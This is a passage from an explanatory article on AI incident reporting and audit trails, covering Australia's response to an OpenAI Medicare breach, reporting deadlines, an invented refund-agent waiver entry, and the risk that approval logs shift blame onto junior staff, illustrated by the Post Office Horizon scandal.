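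Australia is moving towards a duty of its own. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date. The government did not publish the review's findings. It plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

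Much will depend on when the reporting deadline starts to run. If OpenAI had had 15 days from discovery, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have affected the 54 days before discovery. A reporting duty on its own could reward companies for not reading their logs, because the deadline would not start until they discovered something. Lawmakers could also require companies to review logs within a set time, or start the deadline when the company should have noticed the incident. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would also make reviewing logs less risky.

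### Recording who decided

Parliament could reconstruct the Australian delays from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released at a senator's request. A perfect log of the agent's tool calls would have shown the break-in, but not who decided to wait or who rated the impact as low.

For such decisions, Ojewale and colleagues define three types of audit trail entry. An approval authorises something, such as putting a new version into use. A waiver allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that someone has completed a test. Each entry includes the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents.

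In the refund case, a waiver might explain why the agent could pay a card that was not on file. This one is invented:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Waiver |
| Decision owner | Head of customer service |
| Control waived | A person checks any refund to a new card |
| Reason | Backlog of refunds after the holidays |
| Applies to | Mail agent, refund tool version 3.2 |
| Conditions | Refunds up to $300; ends 31 January |
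| Supporting document | Email from the finance manager |

If the refunds happened in March, the investigator would know from the entry that the waiver had expired and would ask why the check was still off. Without the entry, she might conclude that the vendor had forgotten to build the check.

The researchers wrote a small open-source program to show how this could work. Risk and compliance staff can enter decisions by answering a few questions, without touching the application's code. The format can also support stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before anyone puts a high-risk system into use. The researchers have not yet studied whether organisations would use such a trail honestly. People may write reasons that make them look good, or approve whatever the form requires. The trail also misses decisions that nobody consciously made. For example, if nobody at the shop considered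 whether its $300 limit should cover one refund or a whole order, there would be no decision to log.

### Blame and the last person to approve

A serious objection to logging approvals is that it shifts blame to the most junior person involved. Suppose a manager sets a target of 50 refund approvals an hour, and a clerk approves a fraudulent one. The log contains the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved", but not the target, which came up in a meeting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

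Between 1999 and 2015, in what became the British Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on data from an accounting system called Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the accused had little access to such evidence. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing.

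These people needed better access to the supplier's records of known bugs and remote changes. Keeping fewer records would not have protected them. Similarly, the clerk's best defence is a log that also includes the target, the manager who set it, the number of requests waiting and what her screen showed. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to give their human overseers the necessary training, authority and support, and such a log could show whether a deployer did so.

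The objection still matters because managers usually decide what the log includes and have little reason to record their own mistakes. An outside auditor or a union could ask for particular decisions to be logged, and the shop could let employees see entries about themselves before it disciplines anyone. The customer's claim doesn't have to wait for these changes, since a company is normally liable to outsiders for what its employees do at work.

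A log of the clerk's working conditions also records how she works. If it shows that she spent four seconds on each approval, she can use it to prove that she had no time to read them, but the shop can also use it to argue that she was careless. Ojewale and colleagues warn that an audit trail should not become an excuse for monitoring workers, so the shop should decide who can see these figures, and for what purpose, before collecting them.
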